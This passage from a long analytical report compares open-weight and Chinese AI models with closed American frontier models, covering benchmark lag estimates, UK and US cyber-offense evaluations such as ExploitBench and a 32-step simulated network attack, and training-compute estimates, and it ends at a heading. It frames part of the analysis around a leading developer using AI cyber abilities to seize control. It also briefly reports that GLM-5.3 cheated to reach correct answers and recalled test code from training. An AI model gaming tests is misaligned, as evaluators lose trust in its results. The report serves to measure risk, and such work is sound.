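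That is a lag of at least eleven months, and it was still growing at about the time Epoch AI measured an average lag of three and a half months on its public index. The eleven-month estimate covers one kind of work, and the article calls its conclusions tentative.

The WeirdML team later pooled 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, to see whether the pattern was general. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from the first closed model crossing each threshold to the first open model doing so. This gave about 110 gaps. By the spring of 2026 the gap was eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones.

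The eight to ten months are not directly comparable with CAISI's eight, because an open model can cross several thresholds at once. Suppose the best open model scores 20% on a test and a new one scores 45%. If different closed models had passed 25% ten months earlier, 30% nine months earlier, 35% seven, 40% six and 45% five, the method records all five gaps, which average 7.4 months. The lag formula counts only the gap at the new model's own score, which is five months. Kimi K2.5 contributed a ten-month gap in this way, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier when it came out.

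Several other biases lengthen the measured gap. The first model to cross a threshold has often been a little lucky, and since most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, this luck tends to favour closed models. Some private tests are not fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, and ARC Prize has to send its puzzles to a closed developer's servers to test that developer's models. The data also have many holes. Claude Opus 4.7 first judged which crossings to count, and the researchers then overruled some of its rejections. Eight to ten months therefore looks somewhat high as an estimate of the lag. The ratio between private and public tests should be more reliable, because the researchers used one method for both.

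A test can also be hard to tune for because it is unusual. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a benchmark of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photos of three pieces of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. With 60 photos, a score of 80% has a standard error of about five points, or about a month of progress at that rate. Photos of the same piece of furniture are unlikely to be independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

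### Why private tests give longer lags

The 17-benchmark comparison suggests training on public tests as the explanation, but V4's scores in CAISI's table can be explained without it. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, has an overall score of 749 in that table, close to V4's 800. If DeepSeek had inflated V4's public scores, V4 should beat GPT-5.4 mini comfortably on public tests and do no better on PortBench, which is held out. V4 leads by one point on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by three points on PortBench, so its score drops on the held-out test by about as much as that of a closed model of similar strength. V4 also leads by three to seven points on the mathematics tests, but those have only 30 to 58 problems each, so the leads come to about two problems per test. OpenAI could have tuned its small model to the public tests just as hard, so the comparison does not rule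 out that DeepSeek trained on them.

The table suggests that the public tests are too easy to separate these models. Difficulty probably also explains part of the difference among the 17 benchmarks. The public group includes old, nearly solved tests such as MMLU and many scores that developers reported themselves, while the private group includes FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2.

A more worrying possibility for the followers is that their models handle unfamiliar work less well, as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) discusses British cyber tests in which the gap was larger on long tasks, and describes open models as superficially strong but sometimes weaker at generalising. Anthropic sells closed models, so he is not neutral, but K2 Thinking's results on public software and cyber tests fit his view.

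Token budgets might also put the trailing models at a disadvantage. CAISI allowed each model a million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. DeepSeek says that V4 reasons better because its chains of reasoning are longer, and an equal budget hurts a model more if it needs more tokens to do the same work. CAISI names token budgets as one likely reason why its SWE-Bench scores are lower than other evaluators'. It is less clear that budgets could explain the deficit on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of puzzles rather than long tasks with tools.

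Poor hosting can make an open model look worse than it is. Evaluators who want to keep their tasks secret often avoid the developer's own service and use a third-party host that promises not to store data, but these hosts sometimes run the model with subtle faults. WeirdML, METR and Epoch's FrontierMath have all used such hosts, so hosting faults may inflate the gap on private tests. Such faults cannot explain CAISI's results, since CAISI ran the models on its own cloud servers and reproduced the developers' scores on at least one public test.

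Test set-up affects scores substantially even when a model is hosted well. In its July evaluation, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it, a larger difference than the gap between most of the leading models on those tests.

### Objections to CAISI

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to lead, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that it "likely has its own political agenda". There are grounds for this suspicion. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in 2025, the press release from NIST, its parent institute, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Because PortBench is private, outsiders cannot rerun it to check CAISI's figures.

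CAISI's answer is that it fixed its suite in advance. That does not rule out choosing tests that suit American models.

CAISI's published results do not look slanted, however. It found V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and it gave GLM-5.2 a lag two months shorter than V4's on a suite without ARC-AGI-2. The WeirdML researchers, who have no stake in American dominance, found private-test gaps as long as CAISI's or longer. Any bias is probably too small to turn a two-month lag into an eight-month one.

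Political control could do more harm by deciding what gets published, because a government could hide a shrinking gap without altering any scores. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some of its model assessments. Its director had left in July after three months, and his predecessor had lasted four days. By November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre had a new name, had stopped publishing its research, and was informally reporting to a White House office.

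### Whether the gap is widening

The Decoder reads CAISI's chart of V4 as showing a widening gap between the two countries, and contrasts it with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap has stayed roughly constant. CAISI itself writes only that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months.

The better evidence of widening is the 17-benchmark comparison. In it, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of o1-preview's thresholds after 4.3 months, and has since grown on both private and public benchmarks. The two groups share no tests, so their agreement lends the finding some support.

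The lag shows little sign of having kept growing during 2026. The estimates were eight months for V4 in April (CAISI), six for GLM-5.2 in June, about seven on Epoch's furniture test in September, and six to seven for cyber in October (Barry). The tests differ too much for these to count as a trend, but if the lag had been growing by even half a month each month, the estimates would probably have risen noticeably. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* observes that Americans go on describing China as catching up, while evaluations have kept putting Chinese models months behind.

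Kimi K3 is the best candidate for an exception. When Moonshot released it in July 2026, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena's front-end coding ranking and placed above Claude Opus 4.8 for text, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Both judgements came within days of the release and rely on rankings of which answers people prefer, much like the evidence that made V4 look two months behind. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American testing bodies, found K3 significantly below the best closed models, but it covered only cyber capabilities. CAISI then stopped publishing, so K3 never got the kind of general evaluation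 that raised the estimate of V4's lag from two months to eight.

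## Cyber tests: the lag in one capability a leader might use

The lags in the last two sections are averages over many skills. A developer that tried to seize control alone would depend on a few of them, and breaking into computer systems is an obvious candidate. An average can understate or overstate the lag in any one skill. DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on most of CAISI's public tests but was 39 points behind on cyber, which makes up only a fifth of the overall score. The open model GLM-5.2 trailed by about six months overall but by only about four on cyber.

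### AISI's study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first analysis of how far open models trail on them, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each needing one skill. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and eight an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second test is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". A model has to carry out a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to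 100 million tokens, and AISI counted the steps it completed.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
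| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Simulated network | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 months or more |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models. V4 did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best closed model for cyber when it came out, so an earlier closed model may also have matched V4.

The lag was longer on the network for both models. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long job going. Trouble with long jobs is a plausible explanation, because open models did worse on long programming jobs than on short questions in CAISI's tests. But AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks, because it has only a few such networks.

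AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, for example by tuning the agent software to them, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also gave every model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. At the developers' list prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4, so a user could run V4 about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

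A higher token limit can greatly improve a model's results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, which tested models on 291 cyber tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex had an even chance of solving a task that takes a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, it had an even chance on a task that takes 10.5 hours. But extra tokens would help the closed models too. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks twentyfold and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models as before.

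### Whether the cyber lag has shrunk

In earlier tests that it did not publish at the time, AISI found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Its new figure is a few months shorter, but the open models may not have got closer in ability, because each month of lag means a larger gap in ability when the frontier moves faster.

AISI measures the frontier's speed by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, counted in the time that a human expert would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, and treated that as an upper bound. By February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The number of doublings by which a follower trails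 is

doublings behind = lag / doubling time.

A lag of 6 to 10 months is 0.75 to 1.25 doublings at the old pace, and a lag of 4 to 7 months is 0.85 to 1.5 doublings at the new one. On these figures, the open models had not gained on the frontier models and could complete tasks roughly a third to three-fifths as long. But the February estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so it overlaps with the old estimate. If the frontier had been doubling every 4.7 months all along, the lag in 2025 was 1.3 to 2.1 doublings, and the open models did catch up somewhat.

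In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected cyber defenders, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Both did much better than AISI's 4.7-month trend predicted. Help Net Security reports that they solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the suite, and that Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three.

Closed models had reached GLM-5.2's level in February, two months before this jump, so GLM-5.2's four-month lag is not evidence about the jump. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

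### CAISI's result for GLM-5.2

CAISI also estimated a four-month lag for GLM-5.2, using different tests. It fitted a separate IRT scale to cyber benchmarks alone and found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, the same model AISI had matched it with on the short tasks. AISI and CAISI work together, so their results are not entirely independent, but getting the same match from two different sets of tasks is good evidence. Lyptus Research, using its own tasks, found a slightly longer lag of about 5.7 months for open models in general.

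GLM-5.2 was far behind the newest closed models. It scored 39% on CTF-Archive, against 66% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how much control a model can gain over a program with a known flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on it, against 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI tested the closed models with some of their developers' safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The results therefore reflect what Anthropic and OpenAI could do with their own models, which is more than an ordinary customer can do. This makes them the right results for judging what a leader could do alone.

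### Kimi K3 and the hardest level

In July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 5% behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, AISI and CAISI tested its cyber abilities together. UK AISI / CAISI report that it beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench by 32% to 24%. (GLM-5.2 had scored 21% in CAISI's own report, so a few points between two evaluations mean little.)

ExploitBench has 41 tasks and gives partial credit for reaching lower levels of control. The highest level is the ability to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached that level on none of the tasks, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20. K3's 32% score came entirely from the lower levels.

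K3 might still be able to do it despite scoring zero out of 41. If its true success rate were 7%, it would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. But even 7% is far below the leaders' 49%, and the overall score of 32% doesn't show how wide the gap is at the top. ExploitBench also covers only one piece of software, Chrome's JavaScript engine. AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted. They call the results preliminary and give K3's overall cyber score a wider interval than any other model's.

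On the 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. So an open model first completed the attack about three months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, but it was much less reliable.

Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a model has the same chance p of getting through each step. Its chance of finishing is then

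P(finishing 32 steps) = p^32.

If p is 98.5%, the model finishes 62% of the time, about as often as the best closed models. If p is 93%, it finishes 10% of the time, as K3 did. A difference of 5.5 percentage points per step therefore separates a model that usually succeeds from one that usually fails. The real steps are not equally hard, though. A model with p = 93% would complete only about 12 steps on average, but K3 completed 17, so it probably found many of the early steps easy and a few of the later ones very hard.

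A lag of some months can therefore mean lacking a capability entirely, not just having somewhat less of it. On a general index, a model four months behind scores a few points lower and does most of the same work a little worse. But some capabilities have a threshold of skill below which the task fails nearly every time, and partial progress is of little use to whoever wanted the result. In July 2026, the best closed models were past that threshold on ExploitBench's hardest level, and there was no sign that K3 had reached it.

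The difference between never and rarely finishing also matters, because repeated attempts help only a model with some chance of success. A model that finishes one run in ten has about a 90% chance of finishing at least once in 22 runs, if the runs are independent and failures have no consequences. AISI's network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that needs 22 attempts would do worse against a real target, where failed attempts could alert defenders.

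### GLM-5.3: the threshold crossed, and two estimates of the lag

GLM-5.3, an open model that Z.ai released in August 2026, reached the level of Mythos Preview on at least one test. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and says that comparable models "have now arrived".

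*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. With numbers this small, a difference of six could easily be chance. On a private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Z.ai's models therefore went from no successes on that test to four in about two months.

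Anthropic argues for keeping such models under restricted access, so it has a reason to emphasise how capable the open ones are. But it also sells closed models and gains nothing commercially by saying that a free one is nearly as good as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's percentages also aren't comparable with those of the joint assessment. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of Anthropic's attempts, while the leading models in the joint assessment reached the top level on about half the tasks. The latter may have been newer, or the two evaluations may have used different budgets and definitions of success.

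The published estimates of GLM-5.3's lag seem to conflict. CAISI put it at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. On 16 October, Barry and Jaeho Lee at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier.

Epoch's figure comes from its Cyber ECI, an index of cyber benchmarks. Epoch says that many of the tests people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated and hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. Epoch could see the gap once harder tests, including ExploitBench, were available for the index.

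The two estimates may agree, because a lag measured from a later date is longer. Mythos Preview appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3's release in August. If Epoch counted its six to seven months back from its publication date, 16 October, it reached mid-March to mid-April, and both groups place GLM-5.3 at about the level of April's models. If it counted from the release date, its index puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before the jump, which conflicts with Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are comparable. The second reading is possible, since an index covers more skills than exploit development, and a model could match Mythos Preview on one benchmark and trail it on the others.

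Tests by Irregular, an AI security firm, also suggest that GLM-5.3 is strong but still behind. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models about eight months earlier, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical.

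In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that the evaluators had planted in open-source code. Code that the model recalled from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also recall code from training, so this does not necessarily favour the follower, but it makes scores on any test built from public code less trustworthy. ExploitBench uses publicly known flaws in an open-source program, so the near-tie between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview calls for some caution.

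If the tie is real, open models took about four months to go from having none of this capability to roughly matching Mythos Preview. Anthropic was probably ahead for longer than that, since it must have had the model for some time before announcing it. AISI regards such a lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them. A leader with hostile intentions could use the same months to attack. How much it could achieve is uncertain, because AISI's results do not show how these models would perform against defended systems, as AISI acknowledges in findings reported by Help Net Security.

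## Compute accounts: a much larger gap in resources

The estimates so far are all based on how models perform on tests. The followers are much further behind in *compute*, the computing power developers use to build and run models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, the best open model of January 2026, with less than a third of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost three years earlier. By one recent estimate, the United States has 16 times as much AI compute as China.

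### How outsiders estimate training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Companies seldom publish it for their best closed models. Outsiders can estimate it from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is well below 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, run for 90 days at 35% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders often have to guess the number of chips and the length of the run, and an error in either changes the total by the same proportion.

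The other method starts from the model and its training text:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use only a small share of their parameters on any one token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time. For DeepSeek-V2, Epoch AI multiplied 21 billion active parameters by 8.1 trillion tokens and by six, which gives 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

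Estimating training compute from parameter and token counts works well for open models whose developers disclose how much text they used, since anyone can count the parameters. It works badly when a developer publishes only one of the two numbers. Epoch's working notes on GLM-4, a Z.ai model from June 2024, list ten trillion training tokens but include the line "I did not find any information about parameters or compute". Epoch still lists an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With ten trillion tokens, that corresponds to 200 billion active parameters, a size for which the notes had no published source.

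Both numbers are secret for most closed models. Epoch AI has guessed the size of closed models from their serving speed and price. OpenAI served the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for each user and charged $10 per million output tokens. A fast, cheap model is probably small, but a low price can also mean a thin profit margin.

Epoch AI labels each of its compute estimates with a term such as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) calls Epoch's estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's o1 a "speculative guesstimate". The estimate is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the training it added afterwards used little compute. The second assumption gets riskier as developers do more of this later training, in which a model learns from trial and error.

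Even a perfect estimate of training compute would cover only the run that produced the model. It would leave out experiments, failed runs, and the compute a rival spent on a stronger model whose outputs the developer trained on.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Epoch AI compared open and closed models in November 2024 using training compute as well as test scores. According to Time, its researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and looked at compute because it had historically been a good proxy for capability. Time also noted that the proxy is imperfect, because better algorithms sometimes let an open model perform as well as a closed one with less compute.

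In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 on ECI with about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also reached GPT-4's level eleven weeks later, but unlike DeepSeek-V2, it uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token. Training it on DeepSeek-V2's 8.1 trillion tokens would have taken 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 took. Llama's compute would have suggested that open models were about 16 months behind, close to their lag on the tests, while DeepSeek-V2's would have put them much further back than they were.

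### Kimi K2.5 and the closed models

The open models that followed mostly took DeepSeek's route. These are Epoch AI's figures from May 2026 for some of the models with a compute estimate:

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Epoch's label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 21 | likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 33 | likely | 142.0 |
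| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | open | 4.0 | confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 500 | speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | open | 4.9 | confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 66 | speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | closed | 15 | speculative | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 | likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 | likely | 148.2 |

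Kimi K2.5 used 28% as much compute as GPT-4 and scores 22 points higher. Closed frontier models took 29 months to improve by about that much, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The lag formula also works for compute if T is the date when a closed model first used at least as much compute as the follower. By March 2023, GPT-4 had already used more compute than Kimi K2.5 later would, so Kimi K2.5 was more than 34 months behind on compute. That is about six times its 5.7-month lag on ECI, which comes from the same table.

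GPT-5, the first closed model to match Kimi K2.5's score, used about 11 times as much compute. xAI's Grok 4 used about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, which came out six and a half months later and scores slightly higher. Grok 4 also scores below GPT-5, despite using more than seven times as much compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. If so, the compute used in a year's largest training run is a poor guide to how much that year's best model needed.

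The estimate that Kimi K2.5 took less than a third of GPT-4's compute is fragile. If Epoch's figure for Kimi K2.5 is half the true value and its figure for GPT-4 is double the true value, the two models took about the same compute. With errors of the same size, GPT-5 would still have used nearly three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet depends least on guesswork, since neither figure is marked speculative. The two models have almost the same score and came out three months apart, but DeepSeek-R1 used an eighth as much compute.

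OpenAI had plenty of chips but used only 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b, which scores close to DeepSeek-R1. Any skilled developer could apparently have built a model of that level in 2025 with this much compute. Followers need less compute partly because they can copy leaders' methods and train on the outputs of leaders' models. The table does not separate the effects of these two factors.

Epoch AI's table has no compute figures for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6, so this comparison stops in January 2026. In April 2026, Epoch judged that the gaps in training compute between American and Chinese models and between closed and open models had grown, though not dramatically.

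### What the rest of the chips are for

Training compute covers only one model, while a developer's total stock of chips must also support experiments and running finished models. Followers are at a more serious disadvantage in total chips than in training compute.

A final training run can be small. The hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips would finish training Kimi K2.5 in 19 days. But developers first have to run experiments to decide what goes into the final run, and Epoch AI reports that experiments account for most compute spending at AI companies. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai), which have little compute and can copy published ideas, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Some ideas also have to be tested at large scale to see whether they work.

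The stock decides how many copies of a model can run at once:

copies = chips set aside for running the model / chips needed per copy.

A developer with 16 times as many chips as another could run 16 times as many copies of the same model. A follower's model may need less compute for the same job (CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheap to run), which would offset some of this advantage. The leaders' chips are also mostly busy serving customers, and Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. However, a company with that many chips could move some from customers to its own projects, while a company with few chips has little to move.

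One such project is AI research. A developer with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers, so the capability gap could widen even if the ratio of chips stayed fixed. In April 2026, Epoch called these gains perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected them to become game-changing within a few years.

### The United States and China

In a December 2026 article, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and writes about AI risks, put American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. The article doesn't break the number down, and the primary estimate behind it is hard to trace, so 16 is best read as a rough figure. The article also argues for tighter chip controls, and a large ratio helps its case.

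It also gives a ratio for production, which is easy to confuse with the first ratio. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. China produces less because the American and Dutch governments block sales to it of the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, and because American rules have banned sales of fast AI memory to China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips.

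China has more compute than its domestic chips provide because it also gets American chips. In 2026, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in some of the banned chips. The largest channel is renting, since the rules do not stop a Chinese company from using Nvidia's best chips in a foreign data centre. Tencent rents chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway.

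80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, which allows a check on the other figures. If Chinese chips supply only the remaining third, and America has 16 times China's total compute, then America has 48 times as much compute as China gets from its own chips. That is close to the 50-fold gap in production. The check is rough, because it compares a stock with a rate of production and the dates differ. It also doesn't show whether the 16 includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If it doesn't include them, Chinese developers have more compute than the ratio suggests.

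The article also says that on computing power alone researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, while its models trail by six and a half months across dozens of tests. If the 13 months come from the 16-fold ratio, which is four doublings, they imply a doubling at the frontier about every three months. The largest training runs have grown more slowly. In Epoch's table, compute rose 24-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, doubling about every six months, and at that rate a 16-fold gap equals about two years. The 13-month estimate presumably also allows for better algorithms and assumes that Chinese developers have them too.

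The measured lag is far shorter than the gap in chips would predict. Epoch AI puts the average for Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, close to the newer estimate of six and a half. Compute may matter less than people think. Alternatively, Chinese developers may be relying on something that could run out, such as access to the leaders' models, in which case the lag would grow if they lost it. The table of models cannot show which explanation is right, because every follower in it had a leader to learn from.

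### Leading and trailing companies

Companies train models, so the ratio between companies is often more useful than the ratio between countries. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and therefore more than twenty times as much as the smaller of the two. OpenAI spent even more.

China's big technology companies are richer than those start-ups, and the gap for them looks smaller. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year if it spreads the money evenly, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Microsoft's figure is four or five times Alibaba's, well short of 16 times. Still, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Companies spend this money on data centres for all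 their customers, so it doesn't show how much any one AI team gets.

In April 2026, five hyperscalers (companies that run enormous data centres, often for others) owned over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Companies can also use compute they don't own, as the deal between Oracle and Tencent shows. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use, so their access depends on contracts and money. The followers are also weaker financially. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

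It is uncertain whether the resource gap will grow. In April, Epoch guessed, with low confidence, that the overall resource gap had stayed about the same for some time, and that this was why the capability gap had not changed much either. It thought the resource gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of quickly scaling up chip production in China. The enormous American build-out of data centres could even widen it. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Anthropic also attributes Chinese companies' inability to keep up to a lack of compute, though it competes with them and so has an interest in export controls.

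Over a longer period, China could make more of its own chips, and it would have the electricity to run them. Time reports that the country has produced more energy than the United States since 2010 and that a lack of chips is what holds its AI back for now.

### What one graphics card can run

Private individuals have far less compute than any of these companies, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch compared the models on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis index and Arena ratings.

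The answer depends a good deal on which measure one picks. The table applies the lag formula to three small models, using the scores and dates in Epoch's data:

| Measure | Phi-4 (Microsoft, December 2024) | Qwen3 30B (Alibaba, July 2025) | gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7 months | 8 months | 15 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 7 months | 6 months | 8 months |
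| Arena rating | 18 months | 8 months | 15 months |

Phi-4 looks three months behind on a set of science questions but a year and a half behind when people vote on its answers. This difference is consistent with Epoch's warning that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the real-world lag may be somewhat longer than Epoch estimates. Qwen3 30B does about equally well on all four measures.

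Small models also lose some abilities faster than others. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models, and the version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on the MATH benchmark, compared with R1's 97.3%. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it scored only 55.5%, compared with R1's 79.8%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of capabilities.

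The finding does mean that ordinary people can have a useful model that nobody else controls. They can run it offline, without a company watching the conversations or refusing requests, and can train it further. In mid-2025, such a model could perform at roughly the level of o1, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

A single RTX 5090 cannot run the best open models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding them would take 49 cards. The owner also cannot run many copies of a model, so a long job that a company can split among thousands of copies has to run on one card. In September 2026, the best single-chip model was 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, but a gap in scores cannot confirm that the lag is still 6 to 12 months.

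## Case histories: DeepSeek in 2025 and the fast catch-ups since

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, produced the best-known catch-up so far despite the shortage of chips. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that High-Flyer, a hedge fund, bought 10,000 AI chips in 2021, before the American export controls, and set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023. In the year from December 2024, DeepSeek released five main models: V3, R1, an update of R1, V3.1 and V3.2.

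### V3 and R1

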